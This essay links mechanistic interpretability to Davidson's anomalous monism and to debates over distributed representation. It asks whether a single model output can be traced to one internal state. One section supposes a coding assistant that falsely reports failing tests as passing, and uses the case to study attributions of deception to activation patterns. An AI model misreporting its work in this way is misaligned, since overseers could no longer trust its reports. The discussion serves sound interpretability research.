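# Tracing a single AI output to the internal computation that caused it, without a general map of the model's behaviour

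## What it means to trace one output to one internal state

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the word "Austin". The answer is correct, but it doesn't show what inside the model produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the model could have produced the same word. It may have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

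Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such causes inside neural networks. The model learned the steps that lead to "Austin" in training, without a programmer writing them, and they consist of billions of computations for every word, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Much work in the field aims at general knowledge, such as which internal states go with refusals or lies. A narrower task is to look for the cause of one output on one occasion without having that general knowledge first.

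### The parts of a language model

A model reads its prompt as text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. One run from the prompt to a prediction is called a forward pass. The model's weights are numbers set in training that stay the same for every prompt, while its activations are computed anew for each prompt, so they differ between a prompt about Dallas and one about Oakland. An internal state here means a set of activations in one forward pass.

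Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layers through the residual stream. This is a running sum, one for each position in the text, to which every part of the network adds its result. The parts are of two kinds, and the word "component" covers both:

- An attention head takes information from the current and earlier positions and adds it to the stream at the current one. In this way something computed at "Dallas" can reach the final "is".
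- An MLP block (Ferrando and colleagues call it a feedforward block) works at one position at a time. Its units are neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, and that number scales a fixed list of values that the block adds to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every text token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then either takes the text token with the highest logit (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the chosen text token to the prompt and runs the next forward pass.

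Since every component only adds to the stream, the logit of "Austin" is a sum, with one term for each component and one for the original input. (This is exact only if layer normalisation, a rescaling step, is treated as fixed.) Each term measures only a component's direct contribution, but a component can also act through later components, so the largest term may not identify the cause. A state that stands for Texas may add almost nothing to the logit of "Austin" directly and still be the reason a later MLP block adds a great deal.

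*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a neural network is a deterministic function, and that researchers can observe all of it exactly and intervene at any point. Researchers who hold the weights can therefore usually get the numbers behind an output, but they lack an account of which numbers mattered and what role they played.

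### What counts as one output

The smallest output is a single text token, such as "Austin" in the example, which comes from one forward pass. An answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred forward passes, each working on the text that earlier passes produced. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, may run through thousands of forward passes before it deletes a file or sends a message. The output is then an action, and no single forward pass contains all of it.

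Researchers can make a long output easier to trace by narrowing it to the text token that set its course. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for failures on standard benchmarks, including GAIA2, a set of agent tasks whose inputs averaged 12,374 text tokens. They looked for the earliest text token at which the model went wrong. Four language models each proposed a candidate, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers also required an alternative text token that led the model to a correct result when substituted in the same place, and they kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two logits.

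Only 17% of 300 GAIA2 failures passed all these tests. The criteria were deliberately strict and the model had only 4 billion parameters, so this figure does not estimate how many agent failures have a single turning point. It does mean that researchers should not assume a failure has one. If an action builds up gradually, it may not be possible to identify "the" internal state behind it without first specifying a step.

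### The contrast and the random seed

Even for one text token, the question "why 'Austin'?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify an alternative. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." This is a good explanation if the alternative was to drink nothing, but a bad one if the alternative was tea, since thirst would have been a reason to drink either. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

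Two people could name different causes for the word "Austin" and both be right, if they are comparing it with different alternatives. If someone asks why the model wrote "Austin" and not "Houston", a state that stands for Texas cannot be the whole answer, because both cities are in Texas. The search should turn to whatever carries the request for a capital. If the question is why the model wrote "Austin" and not "Sacramento", the state that stands for Texas becomes the obvious candidate.

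*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) brought this form of question to language models, and it has a simple numerical version. Tan and colleagues take the difference between two logits:

Δ = logit("Austin") − logit("Houston")

They then look for what contributed to Δ. Anything that raised both scores equally, such as the grammar that calls for a place name, doesn't affect Δ. Under standard softmax, the first text token is e^Δ times as probable as the second, so a Δ of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable and a Δ of 3 about 20 times.

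Sampling makes it harder to tell whether an internal state caused an output. Suppose that the model gives "Austin" a probability of 80% and the program draws it. A researcher then alters an internal state, runs the model again and gets "Houston". The alteration or a different random draw could have changed the answer. To rule out the second explanation, the researcher has to save the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, and make sure that the second run uses the same draws at the same places.

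Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give an exact method for finding what a particular run would have produced if an internal state had been different. One can sample from a softmax by adding an independent random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. Once those numbers are fixed, the output is deterministic, so one can change an internal state, add the same numbers again and see what the same run would have produced. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the simplest form of this procedure, recording the random numbers during the first run and replaying them after a change to the input. When the numbers have not been recorded, Ravfogel and colleagues infer values that fit the observed text.

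That inference assumes a particular account of how chance entered the sampling. Two sampling procedures can give the same probabilities, before and after any intervention, and still differ in what one particular run would have produced. So if the seed is lost and the actual procedure is unknown, a claim about a sampled output depends partly on a convention about how chance entered. Greedy decoding avoids this problem, which is one reason researchers favour it, though users seldom use models in that setting.

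### Types and tokens

Philosophers distinguish between types and tokens. A type is a kind of thing or event, and a token is one particular instance of it. If the word "Austin" appears twice on a page, the page has two tokens of one type. In machine learning, a "token" is a piece of text. Here, "text token" always has the machine-learning sense, and "token" alone has the philosophers' sense.

In the example, the activations at one place in the network during this forward pass are a token, while "the pattern that goes with Texas" is a type that may occur in many forward passes. Likewise, the "Austin" produced this time is a token event, and answering with the right capital is a type of behaviour. Philosophers of mind have long used this distinction. Some hold that each mental event is identical with some physical event (token identity), although no law connects types of mental event with types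 of physical event.

A researcher cannot alter the original forward pass, so they repeat it with one change. This still tests the single case as long as repeating the pass without the change would produce exactly the same numbers as the original. An unchanged repeat usually comes close, but Tan and colleagues note that running a model at a different numerical precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5, enough to reverse a near tie.

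### Features, circuits and distributed representations

A single neuron is an internal state that is easy to point to, but most of the candidates researchers discuss are larger. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among many activations, that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the computation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe causes a behaviour or a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes finding features first and then the circuits through which they interact.

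In a distributed representation, each item occupies many units at once. Each unit, in turn, takes part in the code for many items.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that language models "smear" concepts over many neurons because they have more concepts than neurons (superposition). "One internal state" may therefore mean a pattern across thousands of neurons rather than a single neuron, and it is disputed whether an output can properly be attributed to such a pattern.

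Researchers also use "feature" both for something inside the model and for the external property it stands for, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The direction in activation space is a vehicle, and Texas is its content, if it has one.

### Three claims about "Austin"

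Statements such as "the Texas feature caused the answer" run together three claims that need different evidence.

**The difference claim** is that this internal state made a difference to this output. In the example, the claim is that a certain pattern of activations in this forward pass made the model write "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The evidence comes from an intervention, in which the researcher changes the pattern, keeps the prompt, the weights and any random draws the same, and looks at the output. The claim has to include what replaced the pattern, because setting it to zero may have a different effect from giving it the value from another prompt.

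Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a stricter standard. They discuss a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if the activations at layer 5 had been those from "The Colosseum is in". In their view, answering this takes three steps: inferring the hidden factors that explain the original run, swapping the activations, and computing the new output with those factors held fixed. This is right, but how much work it adds depends on the case. With greedy decoding and a full record of the run, there are no hidden factors at the level of activations, so the swap answers the question. There are hidden factors to infer when the text was sampled without a saved seed, or when the claim is about an underlying variable that the activations only express.

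**The content claim** is that the state affected the output because of what it represented. Here, the pattern led to "Austin" because it stood for Texas, rather than for Dallas, the American South or nothing at all. Being able to read "Texas" off the activations is not enough to establish this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could tell a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT's predictions hardly suffered. The model may therefore have made little use of information that was present in its activations. Williams and colleagues report a similar requirement from the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who hold that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content.

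In the "Austin" case, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the pattern they had labelled "Texas" with one labelled "California", and the model wrote "Sacramento", which is the kind of change the content claim predicts. But they had chosen the labels by reading many other texts in which the same features were active, so their interpretation already relied on evidence from beyond the single run.

**The general claim** is that internal states of one type produce outputs of one type across cases. For instance, whenever the Texas pattern is active and the prompt asks for a capital, the model writes "Austin". A set of such claims is a general mapping. The evidence has to come from many prompts, with other Texan cities, wordings and languages. Joshi and colleagues insist that a successful intervention on one forward pass does not establish a general claim, and they cite circuits that held up on a test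 set but proved brittle on different inputs.

The difference claim can be true when the general claim is false, and vice versa. The Texas pattern may have produced "Austin" this time even though a memorised phrase produces the answer in most similar prompts. Or the pattern may nearly always produce the right capital, but this time have been active without affecting the output, because the memorised phrase was enough by itself.

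The content claim concerns one occasion, as the difference claim does, but what a state represents seems to depend on how similar states behave on other occasions. A consistent link between a pattern and inputs about Texas is already a regularity, though a narrower one than a general mapping from patterns to outputs. How far a researcher can get without a general map depends on how much of this regularity they need. Can anyone establish the difference claim, alone or together with the content claim, without establishing the general claim?

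## Philosophical arguments about single causes and general laws

Philosophers of mind debated a similar question about brains long before anyone asked it about language models. When someone decides to wave and their hand goes up, the decision seems to have caused the movement, yet nobody can state an exceptionless law linking decisions of that kind to movements of that kind. Philosophers asked whether the decision can still be a cause, and whether it can be an event in the brain, if there is no such law.

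### From type identity to token identity

In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are brain processes, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. The proposal concerns types: pain, whoever has it, is one kind of physical process. Philosophers usually fill in the process as the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. This type identity theory brings a law with it. If being in pain and having one's C-fibres fire are the same property, then each occurs whenever the other does:

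pain ↔ C-fibre firing

The counterpart in a neural network would be a general mapping in which the same pattern of activations underlies every output of a given type.

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s against the type identity theory, which requires that every creature in pain share some physical state that no other creature has. He thought this unlikely, since an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is built very differently from a human one. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that different physical states can produce the same mental state. Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences in 1974. Economists have useful generalisations about payments, but a payment can be a handful of coins or a signature on a cheque, and these have nothing physical in common that makes them payments.

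Many philosophers therefore adopted the weaker view of token identity, which holds that each pain is a physical event but allows a human's pain and an octopus's pain to be physical events of different types. By the same reasoning, even if researchers find no single pattern behind all of a model's correct answers about capitals, any one of those answers could still have an internal cause.

Token identity seemed to leave no reason for believing any particular identity. The philosopher Charles Taylor wrote that there is no ground for identifying the mental with the physical unless a given mental event is "invariably accompanied" by a given brain process. Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), pointed out that "event" here could mean a particular event or a kind of event. A particular event happens only once, so nothing can invariably accompany it. Taylor must have meant a kind of event,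 and if only kinds can be identical, the identity theory assumes laws from the start.

### Davidson's three principles

Davidson's own argument for token identity begins with three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* names as follows:

- **The interaction principle.** Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions played a part in sinking it.
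- **The cause-law principle.** Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
- **The anomalism principle.** There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

A strict law takes account of everything that could prevent the effect. "Struck matches light" is not strict, because the match may be wet. A strict law can still be probabilistic. If it is, the effect may fail to occur even when all the conditions hold, and there is no further reason for the failure.

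The principles seem to conflict. Suppose that the rain outside (a physical event, p) causes Jones to believe that it is raining (a mental event, m). The cause-law principle implies that a strict law covers p and m. We would naturally expect this law to have the form "whenever an event of type P occurs, an event of type M follows", where P is a type of rainfall and M is the belief that it is raining. But the anomalism principle implies that no such law exists.

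Davidson removed the conflict by looking at what the cause-law principle requires. It requires that the two events have some descriptions under which they fall under a law, and these need not be the descriptions that we used when we said that one caused the other. The argument then runs:

1. A mental event m causes a physical event p, or p causes m.
2. Under some description of each, a strict law covers m and p.
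3. That law doesn't use mental vocabulary, because no strict law does.
4. Only physical theory promises a closed system of strict laws, so the law is a physical one.
5. The event m therefore has a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event.

Davidson called the result anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events are physical events, and it is anomalous because no strict law governs them as mental events. Earlier identity theorists had expected laws connecting the mental with the physical to provide evidence for particular identities, but Davidson argued for token identity from the absence of such laws. He also held that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that two events can't be alike in every physical respect but differ in some mental one.

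The weakest parts of the argument are the cause-law principle and step 4. Davidson assumed the cause-law principle in 1970 and defended it only later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his later arguments shows that the laws behind causes must be strict, rather than hold only other things being equal. As for step 4, Davidson tended to count as physical whatever properties appear in strict laws. If that is a definition, it settles in advance that mental properties cannot appear in strict laws.

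### Why beliefs escape strict laws

The anomalism principle rests on a claim about how people attribute beliefs. Davidson asks how one could define, without mental vocabulary, a man's belief that there is life on Mars. Producing the sound "Yes" when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, meant to make the sound and took the question as a question. Each correction to the definition adds another mental condition.

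He explains this by comparing belief with length. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is transitive: if a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a must be longer than c. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect the test or the rods before giving up the rule, because length would make no sense without it. Davidson thinks we similarly have to assume rationality to attribute beliefs and desires. We make sense of one belief only as part of a pattern that is largely consistent and largely true, and we revise earlier attributions as we see new behaviour. Physical theory has no such requirement. He concludes that no strict law could connect the mental and physical vocabularies, since each has its own source of evidence.

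Davidson did not claim to have proved the anomalism principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a gap in each of several attempts to prove it. For example, it isn't enough to say that every belief depends on other beliefs, because the parts of a system of physical measurement also depend on one another. The principle is best taken as a plausible thesis about belief and intention. It doesn't cover pains or tickles, which have no content that could be rational or irrational.

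Davidson allowed rough generalisations, such as that people who want a drink and see a glass of water within reach usually pick it up. He thought that we rely on such generalisations constantly, but held that nobody could sharpen them into strict laws using only mental vocabulary.

### Causation and explanation

The argument depends on separating causation from explanation. For Davidson, causation is a relation between two events that holds however we describe them, while explanation depends on the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. Suppose the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day. Then it is true that the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but that description doesn't explain why the bridge collapsed.

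Internal states of a network also have many descriptions. A researcher could describe the same state as "the Texas pattern", as a list of numbers at a certain layer, or as "the state I looked at on Tuesday". If that state caused the model to write "Austin", all three descriptions refer to a cause, but the one about Tuesday doesn't help anyone understand the answer.

A description can also make sense of an action without identifying its cause. In a 1963 argument, Davidson imagines someone who moves their hand and wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. Any of these desires would make the movement reasonable, but the person may have acted on only one. Davidson answered that the real reason is the one that caused the movement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* says he took explanation by reasons to be a form of causal explanation. The "Austin"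 example has the same structure, since a two-step route through Texas and a memorised phrase would each account for the word, so showing that an explanation fits the output does not establish that it is the right one.

### Anscombe on knowing a cause without a law

Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the idea behind the cause-law principle in 1971. Steward (2022), in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, separates several strands in her argument, and the first concerns knowledge. If a person has exactly one contact with someone who has a contagious disease and then falls ill with it, they know where they caught it. But they don't know that the contact made the illness inevitable, and a doctor asked beforehand could at best have given them odds. Anscombe concluded that necessity is not part of what we mean by a cause. In her view, the common feature of causes is that effects derive from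 them.

The obvious reply is that the contact was only part of the cause. The illness also depended on how close the contact was, how long it lasted, and whether the person was vaccinated, and perhaps all these conditions together made it inevitable. Anscombe answered that this is an assumption, and that we can understand and use the claim that the contact caused the illness without settling whether the assumption is true. Steward agrees with Anscombe's conclusion but finds that this argument alone doesn't establish it. People can recognise a thing without knowing its nature, so they might recognise causes without realising that each one falls under a law. The argument does shift the burden of proof onto those who believe in such laws, and Davidson's later defences of the cause-law principle don't appear to meet it.

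The two philosophers disagree about whether a strict law must exist, but their views on knowledge are closer than they seem. Davidson wrote that it is "possible (and typical)" to know that one event caused another without knowing the law. He said this knowledge then rests on rough generalisations that mostly hold.

Anscombe's patient relies on one of these too. The patient can trace the illness to the contact only because people have already found that this disease spreads from person to person. The example shows that someone can know a single cause without an exceptionless law, but not that they can know it without any general knowledge. A researcher who hopes to trace an output with no prior map needs this stronger claim to be true, and neither Anscombe's example nor Davidson's account of everyday knowledge establishes it.

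### Do mental properties do any work?

The most persistent objection to Davidson's anomalous monism is that it commits him to a version of epiphenomenalism, the view that the mental has no effects. If a decision causes an arm to rise, and the strict law covering this involves only physical properties, then those properties seem to account for the whole effect. The fact that the event was also a decision would make no difference.

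In a 1984 example from Ernest Sosa, a gun goes off with a loud bang and the shot kills someone. The shot was a loud noise, so a loud noise killed the victim. But the loudness had nothing to do with the death, because the victim would have died even if the gun had had a silencer. The worry is that when a decision causes an arm to move, the fact that it is a decision is just as irrelevant to the movement.

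Jaegwon Kim's version of the objection is that if an event's physical properties are enough to bring about an effect, its mental properties cannot separately explain that effect. They could if they were identical with the physical properties or tied to them by strict laws, but anomalous monism rules out both.

Davidson replied in 1993, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of his defences. His most direct answer was that events cause other events and properties don't cause anything, so it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties caused its effect. This follows from his view of events, but Sosa's example still raises a problem about explanation. The loudness of the shot doesn't help to explain the death, while the speed of the bullet does. The critics could therefore ask why mental properties should be any more relevant to an explanation than loudness is.

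Davidson replied that he had denied only strict laws, and that rough laws connecting mental and physical properties could make the mental relevant. He also appealed to supervenience: since a mental difference always comes with a physical difference, mental properties make a difference to what events cause. According to the encyclopedia entry, this appeal gets the dependence backwards. The physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one, so the mental difference can't also explain the physical one.

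A more promising defence is that physical and mental explanations answer different questions. When a woman waves to a friend, activity in her brain explains why her hand went up, but only her wish to greet the friend explains why she waved. This defence works best when the thing to be explained is an action. It has no clear account of cases where a mental state explains a plain physical fact, such as when a decision to drink explains why a glass moved.

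The dispute is still open, and part of it is about what an event is. For Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time. The property is part of the event, so it is fair to ask what it contributed. The question hardly arises for Davidson, who takes an event to be a dated particular with many descriptions. Other philosophers now judge whether a mental property is relevant by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without it, rather than by looking for a strict law. John Campbell has developed a version of this test based on interventions. Sosa's silencer example is an informal test of the same kind, since the silencer removes the loudness and leaves the bullet unchanged. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they alter a state in a model and run the model again.

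### The weights as a covering law

For brains, the strict laws behind mental causes are a promise that some future science may keep. Researchers who hold a network's weights already have something very like one. Let h be all the activations at one layer, across every position in the prompt. The remaining layers are a fixed function G, which the weights define, and the logits z are

z = G(h)

Whenever the same activations h occur in the same model, the same logits z follow. G also gives the logits for activations that have never occurred, so it supports claims about what would have happened if they had. Davidson counts this as one of the marks of a lawlike statement.

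In the "Austin" case, let h be the actual activations and h′ the activations after California replaces Texas. G(h) gives "Austin" a higher logit than "Sacramento", and G(h′) reverses the order. Both results follow from G without any premise about what Texas patterns usually do or how the model usually answers questions about capitals. G is therefore the covering law for the difference claim, even if there is no law for "answering with the right capital" or any other category of behaviour.

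The law describes only the model whose training produced it. It is also exceptionless only as mathematics. A chip can fail, and a change of numerical precision can alter the result, so a machine computes G only other things being equal. In Davidson's terms, the closed system is the physics of the hardware, and G is a very reliable generalisation that rests on it. Sampling is less of a problem, because a strict law can be probabilistic, and the softmax probabilities and the sampling rule together make a probabilistic law.

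Anscombe imagined a ball that falls through an enclosed space, hits other balls and the sides, and lands in one of a row of pipes. A slow-motion film would show which impact led to each stage of its journey. But nobody could have calculated where it would land, since the smallest error in measuring its starting position would grow with every impact. She concluded that people call its path determined because they believe in Newton's mechanics, not because they have worked out the path. With a network, by contrast, researchers can read the starting values exactly and do the calculation. They don't have to decide between Anscombe and Davidson on whether every cause falls under a law, because in this case they have the law and can check it.

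A covering law doesn't by itself identify a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to think late in his career that the strict law behind an action would describe the forces and matter in a region much larger than the person. Such a law doesn't pick out the factor that interests us, as ordinary causal statements do. The same is true of G, which takes in every activation at the layer, including those that carry the grammar of the prompt. G gives the result of any replacement, but the researcher has to choose which part to replace and what to replace it with. Formal definitions of actual cause attempt to specify which of these choices count in establishing a cause.

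### "Because it represented deception"

Suppose a coding assistant reports that its tests passed when they failed. Researchers find a pattern of activations that they have labelled "deception". They replace it and run the model again, and the model reports the failure. The difference claim is true, because changing the pattern changed the report. But the experiment does not show whether the pattern produced the false report because it represented deception or only because of its numerical values.

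Kim's argument applies here almost unchanged. G operates on numbers, and those numbers are enough to fix the logits without any reference to deception. A follower of Davidson would answer that the numbers and the phrase "it represented deception" describe the same state, so it is a mistake to ask which description caused the output. On this view, which description explains the output depends on what one wants to know. The numbers explain why one logit was higher than another, while "it represented deception" might explain why the model gave a false report.

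This seems right about causation, but it doesn't establish the content claim. The shot in Sosa's example was loud, but its loudness explained nothing about the death. Similarly, the pattern might represent deception but affect the output because of some other property, such as its size or its overlap with a neighbouring pattern.

Researchers can test whether the content matters by varying the content and the numbers separately, as far as possible. If it does matter, replacing the original pattern with a numerically different one that also represents deception, perhaps taken from a false report in French, should have much the same effect, while a pattern of equal size that represents something else should not. Each of these trials draws on other runs of the model and relies on a judgement that two patterns have the same content. The claim that content matters therefore requires a rough regularity,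 with exceptions, of the sort that Davidson allowed, rather than a law that every deception pattern leads to a deceptive output.

The philosopher Drew Leder's 1985 objection to token identity supports this. Leder argued that only a correlation between types could be evidence for a particular identity, since nobody can tell an identity from a coincidence by looking at one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this confuses how we find out about an identity with whether it holds. That is a fair defence of Davidson, who argued from first principles that each mental event is some physical event or other. Researchers who label a pattern have no such argument, so Leder's objection still applies to them.

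There is a further complication if content depends on history, as Davidson thought. He was a semantic externalist, meaning he thought the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* describes his thought experiment about a creature that appears out of nothing and is physically identical to a living person. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it had never acquired any concepts. A model with randomly generated weights that happened to match those of Claude 3.5 Haiku exactly would complete the Dallas prompt with "Austin" through the same activations. On Davidson's view, those activations would not stand for Texas, since no text about Texas helped produce them. The output would still be the same, so content in this sense can't be what makes the difference within a forward pass.

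Externalism is controversial, and one can also define a state's content by its role in the network, meaning which inputs activate it and how it affects later layers. The accidental copy would then have the same content as the original, and swapping patterns would be a fair test of that content. The labels in the "Austin" case rest on evidence about this role. "It acted as a representation of Texas" can therefore be true on one theory of content and false on another, even when people agree about what happened in the network.

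### Where the analogy with minds fails

Davidson's argument against strict laws depends on the norms of rationality that govern how we attribute beliefs. Researchers do not label a pattern in a model "Texas" to make the model seem reasonable, or withdraw the label because the model would otherwise seem inconsistent. The argument for anomalous monism in *Mental Events* therefore does not rule out a strict law connecting such patterns with outputs, and it does not show that general mappings are impossible. Whether such a law exists is a question for experiment.

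The premise does apply to some categories. A false report is deceptive only if whoever makes it knows it is false and intends to mislead, so calling a model's report deceptive attributes beliefs and intentions to the model. If such attributions make sense for a model at all, they depend on how much of its other behaviour they fit. Davidson's argument is therefore much more likely to hold for "deception" than for "Texas".

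In one sense, an exceptionless mapping also always exists for a network. Davidson conceded that if only finitely many events fall under a mental description, some physical description may pick out exactly the same events, though it might be only a long, uninstructive list. A network computes with numbers of limited precision and accepts prompts of limited length, so it has only finitely many possible forward passes. For any type of output recognisable from the text alone, there is therefore a complete list of the activations that lead to it. Such a list would be useless, because writing it would require running every case. Researchers want a general mapping that is short enough to learn from some prompts and apply to others.

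The largest difference is in the evidence available. A researcher can return a network to the moment before it produced an output, change one state while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. Nobody can do this with a person to see whether their hand would still have moved without the wish to swat the fly. To find out which desire was responsible, we have to rely on what the person tells us and on what we know about people in general. The researcher doesn't need the rough generalisations on which Davidson thought our knowledge of single causes depends, or anything like the patient's knowledge that the disease is contagious. The researcher does need a state that can change while the rest stays as it was, and William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that a network with distributed storage may have no such state.

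## The argument that distributed storage leaves no particular cause

Alice wants to send some e-mails, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks is there, so she goes to the office. As in Davidson's example of the moving hand, either desire would make sense of what she did, but she may have acted on only one. The wish to send e-mails may have played no part in her going, even though it would have been enough if the assistant had been away. The common-sense view is that there is a fact about which desire moved her, or whether both did.

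In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) use Alice to illustrate an assumption of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. They argue that some neural networks store information in a way that leaves questions like the one about Alice without an answer. If a language model stores information this way, nobody could say which piece of its stored knowledge led to a particular output.

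They give a parallel case about inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Again we assume there is a fact about which of these he did.

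### Propositional modularity

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes to a proposition such as "the hotel is closed". Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for three assumptions that they find in folk psychology:

- Propositional attitudes are functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
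- They are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and we generalise about people in terms of that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- They are causally active. They produce behaviour and other attitudes, and one of them can do so on an occasion when another is idle.

Egan (1995) qualifies the first assumption in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. People therefore gain and lose beliefs at least in small groups, though Egan grants that folk psychology assumes something close to propositional modularity.

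Older models of memory fitted these assumptions well. A semantic network, for instance, has a separate node for each proposition, with labelled links to the concepts in it. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether the search for an answer to a given question activated that node.

### Networks A and B

Connectionist models are networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one, Network A, to judge whether sixteen propositions were true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units (which lie between the input and the output) and one output unit. Each proposition is a string of sixteen digits, in which the first eight stand for an animal and the last eight for an attribute:

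Dogs have fur: 11000011 00001111

Dogs have paws: 11000011 00110011

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs x by its weights w, adds a fixed number b called a bias, and passes the total through a function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b)

The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. The weights from an input of 0 contribute nothing, so "Dogs have fur" uses only half of the weights in the first layer. But six of its eight nonzero inputs are also nonzero for "Dogs have paws", so the two propositions depend largely on the same weights.

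Backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true propositions and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network then classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was among the sixteen training propositions.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Adding that proposition to a semantic network would have meant adding one node. Network B differs from Network A in many places, and they hold that none of these differences is the representation of "Fish have eggs".

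### Two conclusions

Each weight in Network A helps to store many propositions, and information about each proposition is spread over many weights. The network therefore has no distinct part that represents one proposition. Ramsey and colleagues' first conclusion is that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a single computation.

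Network A judged "Cats have legs" true, and one might ask whether it did so because it had stored "Dogs have legs" or because it had stored that cats have fins neither more nor less than dogs do. We would expect a question like this about Clouseau to have an answer. If Ramsey and colleagues are right, it has none for Network A, and any content claim that cites a stored proposition as the cause of one output fails.

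Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues' second conclusion is that these networks have no "projectable" feature in common, meaning that no feature describable in connectionist terms would support a lawlike generalisation about all of them. They therefore reject general claims that link a type of content to a type of internal state.

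The second conclusion is only about differences between networks. A general claim about the Texas pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns one model across many prompts, and that model could use the pattern consistently even if no other model had it. Different weights also don't prove that two networks work differently. For example, Network A gives the same outputs in all 24 possible orderings of its four hidden units, as long as each unit keeps its weights.

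Clark argues in *Beyond Eliminativism* that talk of beliefs may usefully group together physically different mechanisms, even if it picks out no discrete state in any individual. This is similar to Fodor's point about payments. Clark's argument defends generalisations about beliefs, but it doesn't help a researcher find the particular state behind one output.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like Network A, then eliminativism about beliefs is correct. On this view, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, doesn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues don't try to show that human memory works like Network A. A researcher studying a language model can leave eliminativism aside, because the argument about storage applies to a network whether or not people have beliefs.

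### Shared weights and separate effects

The first conclusion assumes that shared storage implies shared activity. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, describe this as the inference that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation they encode. Forster and Saidel reject the inference and offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though the representation is spread out.

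An even smaller network shows how this is possible. Suppose that two input units feed one output unit, and that the network should answer 3 to the input (1, 1) and 1 to the input (1, −1). The weights (2, 1) do this:

2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

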